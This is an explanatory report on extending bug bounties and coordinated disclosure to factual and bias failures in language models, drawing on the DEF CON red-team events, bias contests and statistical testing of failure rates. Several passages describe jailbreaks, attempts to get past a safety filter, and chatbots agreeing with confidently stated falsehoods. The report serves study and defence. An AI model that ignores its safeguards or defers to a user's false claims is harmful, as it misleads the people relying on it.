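# Bug bounties for factual and bias failures in AI models

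## Bug bounties, coordinated disclosure and errors in language models

A bug bounty is an organisation's offer to pay outsiders who report faults in its products. The practice comes from computer security, where the fault is usually a flaw that could let an attacker steal data or take over an account. Google has run such a programme since 2010 and awarded more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The US Department of Defense, Starbucks and hundreds of other organisations also pay hackers for reports, and a few have offered bounties for problems other than security flaws. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which researches the harm that algorithms do, cites the game maker Rockstar Games, whose bounty covered mistakes by its cheat-flagging software, and Twitter, which in 2021 offered prizes for evidence of bias in its picture-cropping software. Bounties for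 false and biased answers from language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would extend the practice further.

Bounties usually go together with coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter tells the developer (the "vendor" in security papers) about a fault first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. The *CERT Guide to CVD* explains the delay on the grounds that news of an unrepaired fault can help attackers more than users. The guide is the handbook of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered such disclosures since 1988. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) points out that users may also stay uninformed while they are still exposed. A bounty makes private reporting a condition of payment. In return the reporter gets money, recognition and normally a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system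 in good faith and within the rules.

### The life of a security report

In 2025 the researcher brutecat found a way to obtain the phone number behind any Google account through an old form for recovering forgotten usernames. *Leaking the phone number of any Google user*, brutecat's account of the finding, includes a dated log of Google's response. The log roughly follows the phases in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

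Outsiders look for faults with no guarantee of payment, since nobody owes them anything until a report proves valid. One report went to Google on 14 April 2025. Google asks reporters to give clear steps for reproducing the fault and to explain its security impact. Instead of reporting directly to a company, some reporters go through a third-party coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report on and coordinates the companies' responses when a fault affects several of them.

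Google triaged the report the next day. Triage means sorting incoming reports by validity, novelty and urgency. Google says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it receives around 200 reports a week, and that the priority a report gets at this stage determines only its place in the queue, not whether it earns a reward or how much.

Next a security engineer works out whether the fault is a security bug and, if so, reproduces it and assesses the damage it could do. This can take a couple of weeks. If the report is valid, the engineer files a bug with the team that owns the product. Google's "Nice catch!" message, dated 25 April in the log, was probably sent at this point.

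Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, and found that reviewers had not accepted 1,400 of them. The share among all reports is probably higher, because people have little reason to publish a report that failed. Some rejected reports concerned products outside the programme's scope, while others described intended behaviour or a real fault too minor to act on. HackerOne also keeps a reputation score for each reporter. According to its *Report States*, a reporter gains seven points for a report that leads to a repair, loses five for one without a valid, reproducible issue, and loses ten for spam.

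A valid report is a duplicate if someone else has already reported the fault or the developer already knows of it. Google marks a report as a duplicate if an outsider reported the fault first, and closes it under a different label if its own staff found it first. The panel that decides on payment can also discover the overlap after the engineer has accepted the report. Only the first person to submit a valid report gets the bounty, so someone who does the same work but reports later gets nothing.

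The first reporter's payment depends largely on severity, a rating of how much harm the fault can do. One widely used scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. At Google, a panel weighs severity and impact and usually decides within two to three weeks. On 15 May it awarded the researcher brutecat $1,337 because it judged the impact high but an attack unlikely. brutecat appealed the same day, arguing that the attack had no preconditions and that a victim could not notice it. A week later the panel raised the likelihood from low to medium and the total award to $5,000, although the fault itself had not changed.

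The product team is responsible for repairs. Google had temporary protections in place by 22 May and confirmed on 6 June that it had retired the form. A security engineer at Google verifies a repair before the company counts a report as fixed. HackerOne has a stage in which the original reporter also tests the repair. Deployment, the last phase on CERT/CC's list, can mean waiting for thousands of customers to install an update, but Google controlled the servers and could switch the form off itself. The researcher published 56 days after the first message, on 9 June, the date the two sides had agreed on in May.

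Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

### Unpaid channels, contests and hired testers

An organisation can invite reports without paying for them, through an email address or a web form. This is often the only option for complaints about what an AI model writes. Google's bounty for AI products excludes hallucinations (invented facts), as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* noted, although the company encourages people to report problems with content by other routes. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to did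 not know that such channels existed, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had little in common, and one had seven fields while another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

A bounty can be a standing offer or a contest. A standing offer pays for each new valid report. A contest opens and closes on fixed dates, and judges rank the entries, so a valid report may win nothing if others are better. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for programmes that paid outsiders to find bias in AI systems and found five, all of them contests, with published prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggested in 2023 that AI companies might run open contests with a panel of judges, or privately invite trusted bug hunters to test their internal systems.

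Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. Bounty hunters do this too, but a developer can also hire people to do it and pay for their time whether or not they find anything. Under a bounty, the searchers bear the cost of a fruitless search, which is attractive to the developer but much less so to a specialist whose hours are expensive. Hired testers can also start work long before a product is on sale, whereas Gal-Or and colleagues treat the bounty as a complement to internal testing that comes after release.

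### The design choices

In 2022, Josh Kenway, Camille François and three colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League studied how far security bounties could be used for algorithmic harms. They divided the design of a bounty into a set of choices, which Kucenko and colleagues later used to compare the bias contests. The right-hand column of the table draws on Kucenko and colleagues' account of Twitter's contest.

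| Choice | Options | Twitter's contest, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the target | Accept reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them, or about any organisation | Twitter invited reports on its own software |
| Pay | Non-monetary benefits only; a bounty for each new finding; a temporary contract; a salary | Prizes of $7,000 in total |
| Disclosure | Reporters publish freely after a set time; reporter and developer coordinate publication; reporters may not publish | Free publication after a set time |
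| Participation | Open to everyone, or by invitation | Anyone with a HackerOne account |
| Management | A platform runs the programme, the organisation runs it, or they divide the work | Twitter and HackerOne divided the work |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited | One week |
| Scope | From a short list of faults and systems to all of them | One image-cropping system, many kinds of harm |
| Depth of access | From a "closed box", with only what the public can use, to an "open box", with extra access such as source code | Open box: the model and its code |

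These choices depend on one another. Twitter could let participants inspect its cropping software because the software was already public and partly out of service, so the company had few secrets left to protect. The public cannot use an unreleased model, so even an outsider who only wants to type in questions needs the developer's permission, and a developer that grants it will want a say in who takes part and what they publish.

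Depth of access also affects who can usefully take part. Entrants in Twitter's contest had to submit code that reproduced the harm. A pharmacist checking answers about drug interactions needs only a chat window and a reference book, so requiring code would exclude many people with relevant expertise. Kucenko and colleagues argue for lower technical requirements for this reason, and AJL warns against building a community of testers that prizes technical skill and leaves out people from other fields. AJL adds that reports are of little use unless the organisation has the "digestive systems" to assess and act on them.

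### Why language models err, and why the errors vary

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. This process favours likely text, so it favours true statements only to the extent that they are also likely.

Predicting the likeliest continuation works well for common knowledge, since the capital of France appears many times in the training text. The year in which a minor nineteenth-century botanist died may appear once or never, but the model still gives a year in the right century, with no sign of doubt. The result is a factual failure, an answer that states something false or invented as true. Some failures have simpler causes, such as mistakes in the training text or facts that changed after training ended.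 Later stages of training, in which people or other programs score whole answers, remove many errors, but they can also favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Many products now let the model search the web before it answers, which helps with obscure facts but also brings in errors from the pages it finds.

A bias failure is a systematic, unjustified difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. Kucenko and colleagues name three sources of bias in AI. The data may over-represent some groups and under-represent others, designers may build in biased assumptions, and users may bring their own prejudices through the data they supply or the way they use the system. Their example of skewed data is a recruiting tool, since abandoned, that Amazon trained on past résumés, mostly from men. It marked down résumés containing terms associated with women. A language model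 learns from far more text, but it picks up bias in the same way. If the texts mostly call nurses "she" and surgeons "he", the model is more likely to use those pronouns too.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. If a prompt produces a false answer 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has a roughly 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, even though the bug report was accurate. A single bad answer is therefore weaker evidence than a failure rate, which is the share of sampled answers to a defined set of prompts that are wrong or biased.

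Answers vary by chance, but also with the model's version, the earlier conversation, the developer's hidden instructions and the product through which the user reaches the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, and either omit the other details or leave them to a free-text box.

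Google could stop the phone-number leak by retiring one form, but the false answer about the botanist has no single source that engineers can remove. The code that runs a language model is generic and may contain no mistakes. The answer comes from the model's weights, each of which also contributes to a vast number of other answers, so engineers cannot look up the line where the wrong year is stored. They can train the model further, change its instructions, give it a search tool or add a filter. Any of these may correct the answer to one wording of the question but not to another, or introduce errors into answers that used to be right.

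Such errors usually come to light after launch, when a user notices one and posts a screenshot, so the developer learns of it along with everyone else. In 2020 a group of AI researchers, quoted in Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*, suggested that users might raise concerns with companies "instead of seeking recourse in the court of public opinion" if they had a way to do so and could earn money for it. Could people who know the subject find these errors and report them privately before launch?

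## What counts as a reportable factual or bias failure

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have offered outsiders money for reporting security faults in their AI products, but all four have excluded false answers from those bounties. Their reasons for doing so are the main argument against paying for reports of factual failures.

Google's (2023) list of AI faults for bug hunters puts factually incorrect content out of scope when people generate it in their own session, but hidden instructions that alter another person's account are in scope. The distinction follows the logic of security, in which an attacker harms a victim. A chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine may harm the person who asked, but it involves no attacker.

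Google moved AI faults into a separate bug bounty programme in October 2025 but still excluded content-related issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", since its primary goal is to attract security and abuse reports with "timely, valuable rewards". *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, by Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), gives a more practical reason. The feedback button in each product records details such as the model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

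Together these statements suggest that a panel can decide rewards faster than Google can correct a model. A panel can set the reward for a security fault within weeks. But if correcting a false answer means changing how the whole model is trained, which may take months and draw on many complaints, Google cannot easily tell which report led to the improvement or what that report was worth.

OpenAI objects that there is nothing definite to repair. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* (2023) quoted the rules of the company's first bounty, which described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has largely kept to that position. OpenAI (2025) excludes hallucinations from its policy on CVE numbers, which identify security faults in a public catalogue. In March 2026 the company opened a second bounty, for safety problems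 that are not security faults. OpenAI (2026) pays for, among other things, text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's AI agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf), if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. The company will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Suppose a pharmacist showed that a model overstates the safe dose of a drug in 5% of its answers. The error could directly cause harm, but OpenAI requires a rate of 50% for a hijacked agent, and no discrete step would fix the error. Rewards in the safety programme go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI can pay far more for faults that it considers a better fit. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000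 with bonuses* that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000.

Microsoft and Anthropic have both excluded factual errors from bounties, and both have rules for faults that a developer can address by changing its documentation. A bounty that Microsoft ran for invited researchers in February and March 2026 excluded content that appears "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive", which people could report separately as "AI derived harm". Faults that Microsoft could address through documentation alone also typically earned nothing. Anthropic's May 2026 policy puts hallucinations out of scope but offers a discretionary $100 for a report that leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation. In the fullest trial of a bounty for flaws in a language model, by contrast, reporters earned money by proving that the documentation needed to change.

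### Testing a model against its model card

Generative Red Team 2 took place over two days in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the reviewers' perspective. The 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

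The organisers wanted to address harms that security reporting does not handle well. One of their examples is the lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts even though there was no attacker. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such a case is the expected result of a known failure rate or the sign of a deeper problem that the developer ought to disclose. One false citation cannot settle this, because any model with a failure rate above zero will produce some bad answers. A systematic flaw is a pattern of bad answers across many prompts that contradicts the developer's claims about the model.

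This definition only works if the developer has made claims about the model. Test scores alone do not show what a model is for, so the organisers wrote a new model card, which is a developer's published statement of a model's purpose, performance and limitations. They made its claims deliberately ambitious, including that the model supported all common uses of a language model, which gave participants plenty to disprove.

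Reviewers judged each report by three criteria. "Significance" meant that the flaw mattered, not that it was statistically significant. "Evidence" meant that the data supported the claim, and "consistency" concerned whether the behaviour violated the model card. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) noted that the previous year's event had focused on one-off prompts that drew unwanted responses. This time, participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers.

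Most of the hackers' submissions were attempts to get past WildGuard. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the reporter had demonstrated one more instance of a known type of failure. So during the first day, the reviewers split the bounty into two tiers, paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw.

The small payments kept people interested, but they also brought in many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), because participants could mass-produce them and collect $50 for each. The reviewers eventually stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, so anyone who submitted one had to demonstrate a more general failure and compete for the $500 tier.

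One participant, a security engineer, was annoyed when the reviewers turned down his single prompts and again when they withdrew the $50 payments for jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, he learned to build a systematic case. He earned $2,350, including two payments of $500 and a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers design such programmes around systematic violations of the model card and give limited recognition to single instances. One participant's experience is weak evidence for a payment scheme, but the large number of jailbreaks submitted is good evidence that an uncapped reward for single instances attracts the submissions that are easiest to produce.

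The reviewers also found that they had mistakenly connected WildGuard to OLMo too permissively. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, OLMo was prompted to try again and refuse, but the answer wasn't blocked. Many reports therefore reflected how the two models were connected. The same could happen with any commercial chatbot that combines a model with filters, hidden instructions and a search tool. Claims about the model alone are hard to test when users have access only to the whole product.

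### The laws that did not exist

The prize for the best single submission went to a factual failure. Like most of the others, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, began with a jailbreak. It switched between English, Japanese and Korean, and earned a first bounty. On the second day the organisers required reports to be in English, because reviewers had trouble grading the other languages. They also explained the new tier, which called for hundreds of samples. In an account for CSET, Shea-Blymyer describes being confused by this until an organiser made clear that the task was to attack the model card.

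The card advertised broad abilities and did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first collected common misconceptions about the law and tried to get OLMo to agree with them. It often did, but checking each answer took close reading. Shea-Blymyer then asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt, a supposed lawyer with a case about food trucks asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo identified it as H.B. 535 and described its provisions. Because the bill did not exist, any summary of it had to be false, and nobody needed to compare the answer with a statute.

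Shea-Blymyer reported eight prompts of this kind that drew false answers with high probability, with figures for each. The reviewers replied that the report was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts. Shea-Blymyer revised some of the original prompts, wrote 12 more about other imaginary documents and resubmitted. The finding covered a whole class of use, and the organisers added a warning to the card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified professional.

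The report showed that OLMo would invent laws in response to many different requests, which one invented bill could not have established. The outcome may still seem modest. According to McGregor and colleagues, other documentation that the participants had not seen already ruled out legal advice, so part of what the report exposed was a gap between two documents. The new wording also did not stop OLMo from inventing laws. McGregor and colleagues expect it to make such harm much less likely among responsible users, but lawyers who do not check citations may not read model cards.

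The case also shows that when the card is the standard, a developer can reduce what it has to pay for by promising less. McGregor and colleagues distinguish between developers that allow every use except those they have ruled out and developers that allow only the uses they have listed. Under the second approach, an invented law counts as a flaw only if legal research is on the list. McGregor and colleagues even advise organisations that cannot judge reports in some field to consider prohibiting use in that field, which is sensible for safety but narrows what counts as a flaw. Customers are the main check on this, since a company that wants to sell its model to law firms cannot easily disclaim legal uses.

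### How many wrong answers are enough

Shea-Blymyer had no published figure to disprove, because the card did not cover legal advice. Other parts of the card did give figures, such as a claim that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. That claim allows a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, so a reporter who gets the model to answer one such question, or even several, has not contradicted it.

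Suppose the reporter draws 200 of these questions at random and asks each one once. If the true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, the model will answer about ten of them, but chance could make it seven or thirteen. A binomial test works out how surprising the actual count would be if the developer's claim were true. The probability of at least *k* failures is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(200−i), summed from i = k to 200,

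where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 200 answers are the failures.

| Failures in 200 answers | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 55% |
| 13 | 6.5% | 20% |
| 16 | 8% | 4.4% |
| 19 | 9.5% | 0.6% |

The reporter needs 16 failures under the common convention that a result is significant if it would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A stricter developer that accepted only a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm would ask for 19. If the model's true failure rate were 10 per cent, twice what the card allows, a test of this size would produce at least 16 failures about 86 per cent of the time.

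A sample of 20 is much less useful for this purpose. It takes four failures to reach significance, and a model with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would produce at least that many only about 13 per cent of the time. Twenty prompts were enough for the imaginary laws because OLMo failed so often. Small samples can expose gross failures, but distinguishing a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one takes hundreds of answers.

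The 200 answers also need to come from 200 different prompts, because repeating a prompt measures how reliably that prompt fails and reveals little about the rest of the category. Suppose a reporter writes 20 prompts and runs each ten times, and two fail every time while the other 18 never do. The count of 20 failures out of 200 looks overwhelming, but the reporter has found only two bad prompts out of 20. If 5 per cent of all prompts were bad in this way, a set of 20 would contain at least two about a quarter of the time.

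With a large enough sample, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In a run of 10,000 questions, a failure rate of 5.5 per cent would be significantly higher than 5 per cent, although few users would notice the difference. Reviewers therefore still have to decide whether an excess matters, which depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

An average can hide a model's failures on one group. Shea-Blymyer, writing for CSET, asks whether the model card would need to change if the model refused only 90 per cent of toxic questions about left-handed people. The card's claim about minority groups as a whole could still be true. If one group is the subject of 5 per cent of the questions, and the model fails on half of those and 2.6 per cent of the others, its overall failure rate is about 5 per cent. A bounty that tested only the published average would reject a report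 about that group, so reporters need to be able to define a narrower category and show that the general figure misleads people about it.

### Prompts that the reporter picked

The calculation assumes a random sample, but a reporter has a strong incentive not to supply one. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5 per cent of questions about drug interactions and a reporter asks 400. About 20 answers will be wrong. If the reporter submits only those 20, the apparent failure rate is 100 per cent.

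At DEF CON, the organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so the reviewers could see the other 380. This record exposes the crudest form of selection, but only if someone checks it. In several cases, McGregor and colleagues spot-checked the data and found that it did not support the reporter's argument. A log also covers only the system that keeps it. Anyone can download and run OLMo, so a participant could have searched privately for prompts that produced bad answers and entered only those on the official page.

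Searching widely can mislead even an honest reporter with a complete log. Someone who tests 20 subjects with 200 questions each, on a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent in every subject, has about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one subject with 16 or more failures. The reporter will naturally write up that subject.

Fresh prompts solve both problems. The reporter defines the category, for example "requests to summarise a state law that does not exist". The reviewer then writes new prompts that fit the definition, runs each one once and counts the failures. If the reporter's prompts fail 60 per cent of the time and the reviewer's fail 6 per cent, the reporter has probably found some unlucky wordings rather than a flaw in the category. A subject that looked bad by chance has a 4.4 per cent chance of crossing the threshold again.

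This can be unfair to a specialist if the reviewer does not know the field well enough to write probing questions. A pharmacist may have noticed that the model makes mistakes about older drugs with similar names, and a reviewer who asks about aspirin and ibuprofen will miss them. It would be better for the pharmacist to supply a long list, say 1,000 pairs of drugs from a standard reference book, and the reviewer to draw 200 at random. The pharmacist then chooses the area to test without controlling which questions count.

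### Paired prompts for bias

A bias failure is harder to see in one answer than a factual failure. If a model advises a landlord to reject a tenant called Jamal, the advice may be poor without being biased. Whether it is biased depends on what the model would have said about an otherwise identical tenant called Greg.

A paired-prompt test checks whether an applicant's name affects the model's advice. The tester writes 200 rental applications that vary in income, references and rental history, and sends each one to the model twice, changing only the name to suggest a different group. Suppose the model gives the same advice about both applicants in 170 pairs, but recommends one and rejects the other in the remaining 30. Chance alone will cause some disagreement, but if the name makes no difference, the disagreements should favour each group about equally often.

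If 22 of the 30 favour Greg and eight favour Jamal, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. For a split of 18 to 12, the figure is about 36 per cent, so that result would not prove bias. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The 170 pairs in which the advice matched do not affect the test, but they do affect the size of the gap, because 14 more recommendations out of 200 is a difference of seven percentage points.

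Names also suggest age and social class, so swapping them can change more than the tester intended and skew the test. Using several names for each group helps. When the output is a description instead of a yes or no, someone can remove the names and have people judge which of the two texts is more favourable. Those judgements can then be counted in the same way. Reviewers can draw fresh pairs just as they draw fresh questions.

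A model should give a man and a woman different answers about prostate screening, so a report of that difference does not identify a bias. Some biases have no natural pair of prompts to compare. If a user asks for ten notable chemists and the model lists ten men, the reviewer must decide how many women the list should contain. The reviewer could defend using half, women's share of chemists today, or their share of prizewinners over the past century, but these standards give different results. A bounty could accept such reports only if the developer had said in advance which standard it meant to follow.

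### When the right answer is in doubt

At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues found that whether people judged an answer harmful could depend on why the user wanted the information, and that some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Reviewers of factual reports face similar disagreements. Most reference books list the Nile as the longest river, but some researchers argue for the Amazon. A cautious rule would treat an answer as false only if no serious source supports it. This rule would miss some answers that present one side of a dispute as settled, but reviewers would not have to settle the dispute themselves.

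Some facts change, so a correct answer can become wrong without any change in the model. The number of known moons of Saturn, for example, has risen several times in recent years. A report therefore needs to include the date of each answer and whether the model could search the web. If the model has no search tool and its model card gives the date on which the training data ends, the developer has already disclosed that the model lacks information about later discoveries. That disclosure does not excuse a product that searches the web and presents its answer as current, or a model that makes up a discovery.

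The reference source may also be mistaken, and even a few errors can distort a test. If a model's true failure rate is 5 per cent, as its developer claims, and the answer key is wrong 3 per cent of the time, some correct answers will count as failures and the apparent rate will rise to nearly 8 per cent, or about 16 failures in 200. That is the threshold for a significant result, so the developer would fail about half of such tests even though its claim is true. To catch these errors, the reviewer needs to check only the 16 or so apparent failures against a second source, preferably one that did not copy from the first.

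Questions about imaginary laws avoid most of this trouble, which partly explains why they made such a good entry. But they test only whether a model goes along with a false premise. A model could learn to reject every imaginary law and still misstate real ones, and someone would need to know the law to notice those errors.

### How much of the objection remains

Paying only for systematic flaws removes part of Google's objection. The reviewers at DEF CON could judge reports within two days because they paid for proof of a flaw and did not have to wait for a repair. Their logs also contained the prompts and answers a developer needs to diagnose a flaw, and a commercial bounty could add the model version and the user's settings. A report based on 200 sampled answers also saves Google some of the work of gathering many separate complaints.

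OpenAI's point about discrete repairs still holds, because proof that a model often invents laws does not show an engineer how to stop it. The immediate remedy at DEF CON was a warning. Microsoft's bounty typically did not reward that kind of change, and Anthropic may pay $100 for it. Whether such a report is worth $500 or more depends on how much a developer values knowing its model's failure rate in law or pharmacy before customers discover it. The trial does not settle that, because the participants were mostly hackers trying to defeat a filter, and the reviewers could coach them in person.

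The systematic-flaw rule also fits badly with the failures that cause the most embarrassment. A screenshot of one absurd answer can spread just as widely if the model gives that answer once in a million attempts as if it gives it half the time. But the rare answer earns nothing under the rule, or at most a small payment of the kind that brought in the flood of jailbreaks. The bounty would be good at finding frequent errors but would leave many of the strangest ones for the public to discover.

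## What the public and subject experts have found

The same convention had hosted a much larger contest with looser rules a year before hackers tested OLMo. At the Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023, 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make chatbots produce bad output. They sent more than 165,000 messages to models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

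*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks. One task in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, was to get a model to claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence. Others were to get it to produce faulty mathematics or false statements about geography or law. Contestants needed only one bad answer to complete a task. ITPro Today reported that they made 2,702 submissions, and that the judges accepted 76 per cent of those on mathematics, 61 per cent of those on geographic misinformation and 45 per cent of those on legal misinformation.

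Contestants chose which answers to submit, so these figures are not failure rates. They held more than 17,000 conversations, over six times the number of submissions.

The differences between subjects are hard to interpret too. Anyone with a phone can check a multiplication, but a contestant with no legal training may not know whether a statement about the law is false. The lower figure for law could mean that the chatbots were more accurate on law than on arithmetic, or that contestants often submitted answers that were correct. One of the contest's organisers conceded in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single samples "can tell you where to look" but do not properly evaluate a model.

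OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' transparency report. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied models wrapped in extra filters. The data did not identify which was which, so the organisers could describe chatbots in general but not rank them. They found that the most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use. Contestants who spoke with authority about a subject could get a chatbot to agree with them even when they were wrong, and the organisers warned that users may do the same by accident when they mention their opinions or background.

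The percentages are now out of date, since leading models no longer get wrong the sums that chatbots failed in 2023. The observation about authority is less dated, because clinicians later found much the same thing.

### Contests for bias

The US Department of Defense ran the bias contest that most resembled a conventional bug bounty. In early 2024 it invited members of the public in the United States to question an open-source language model through a chat page, with no coding required. They had to find plausible military tasks in which the model favoured or discriminated against a legally protected group. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings reached the final round. The prizes totalled $24,000. The winner received $9,000, and each person who got through the qualifying round received $250.

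The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, submitted 150 findings and described the experience in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. When Hoodlet asked which company proposals should go forward and included details about the chief executives, it regularly chose companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. It tended to select young men for medical research, even when the prompt told it to pick a diverse group.

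Hoodlet began recording the tests to prove that the findings were reproducible. In one test, the model chose the same three of five people ten times in a row. Hoodlet calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06 per cent of the time, though the correct figure for random picks is one in a billion. But a model that always picked the first three names on the list would also have produced this result, whoever those people were. Hoodlet eventually adopted something closer to a paired-prompt test, holding most details constant and changing one or two.

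The reviewers were also learning as they went. They dismissed some findings because the model had hedged, for instance by describing women as "likely" to be caretakers in the home. In other cases they reproduced the answer, but the client decided, without explanation, that it was not biased. Hoodlet attributed much of this to the lack of an agreed way to classify and score biases.

*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Bias-a-thon" that ran for three weeks in late 2023 at a large US university. The contest let entrants define bias themselves. Fifty-two students and staff submitted 75 valid prompts and competed for $2,500. One entrant asked for pictures of academics winning awards at a computer science conference and got pictures of only men. Another asked a model whether to hire an undergraduate or a language model for a data analysis job, and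 complained of bias when it chose the language model.

Guo and colleagues later turned 66 of the prompts into a standard form and ran them on nine models. They counted 53 (80 per cent) as reproducible, but their threshold was low. A request for a story, for example, counted as reproducible if any of the nine models gave one answer that an AI judge considered biased. With ten answers from each model, a harmless prompt would meet that threshold about 60 per cent of the time if the judge wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of harmless answers. For prompts that offered two options, they measured how strongly a model preferred one of them, and this measure has the same weakness as Hoodlet's ten repetitions.

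The contest suggests that knowing a subject well may help people find bias. Guo and colleagues call the entrants non-experts because most had little technical training in AI, but some knew other subjects well. An entrant with a master's degree in religious studies recommended asking about "something that you know a lot about", because an entrant could then notice when a model told only one side of a story. Specialists in AI, by contrast, tend to look for technical ways around a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues compared the two groups' strategies but not their results.

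### Who wins

Several contests called bias bounties did not involve finding bad answers. In 2022 the non-profit Bias Buccaneers gave entrants 15,000 computer-generated faces and asked them to build software to label each one by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. It offered $16,000 in prizes, but Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of the winners.

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the 2023 DEF CON challenge, used data from that event for its first bounty in 2024. It held separate competitions for factuality, bias and "misdirection", which covered hallucinations that could mislead a user. Entrants at the beginner level didn't need to program. They looked for subjects missing from the data and wrote five prompts for each that would draw harmful answers. The winner in each category received $800. Advanced entrants competed for $1,500 by building a program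 to predict whether a prompt would produce a bad answer, which probably excluded most subject experts, such as pharmacists.

Humane Intelligence's later contests moved further from language models. According to its *Bias Bounty*, they dealt with extremist images, where to plant trees and, in late 2025, how accessible video meetings are to neurodivergent people. The organisation then announced that it would move its programme to Zindi, a data science platform, partly to involve more people without advanced degrees.

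Kucenko and colleagues looked up the winners of the early contests and found mostly engineers, data scientists and others with quantitative training, which is unsurprising where the task was to build a model. The tree-planting contest also accepted written position papers, and its winners included someone with a background in ecology. But the Defense Department's contest required no code, and a security professional still won it. Technical people may be better at these contests, or they may just be more likely to hear about them and enter. Determining which would require knowing who entered and lost.

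The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, held on Zindi in March and April 2026, offered $5,000 in prizes and drew 42,329 submissions in a month, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026). The 320 participants wrote in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and other African languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, the organisers used software to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, had several AI judges score each remaining entry on a 20-point scale that included cultural specificity, and required entries to produce the bad behaviour consistently. That left 4,216 prompts, about a tenth of the total.

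Misinformation accounted for 9.3 per cent of the accepted prompts, unsafe medical advice for 7.7 per cent and bias or discrimination for 7 per cent. The largest categories were harmful instructions and illegal activity, and the most common technique was role play. So even here most participants concentrated on getting models to break rules, as the hackers had with OLMo, and fewer than a quarter of the accepted prompts involved failures close to those a factual and bias bounty would cover.

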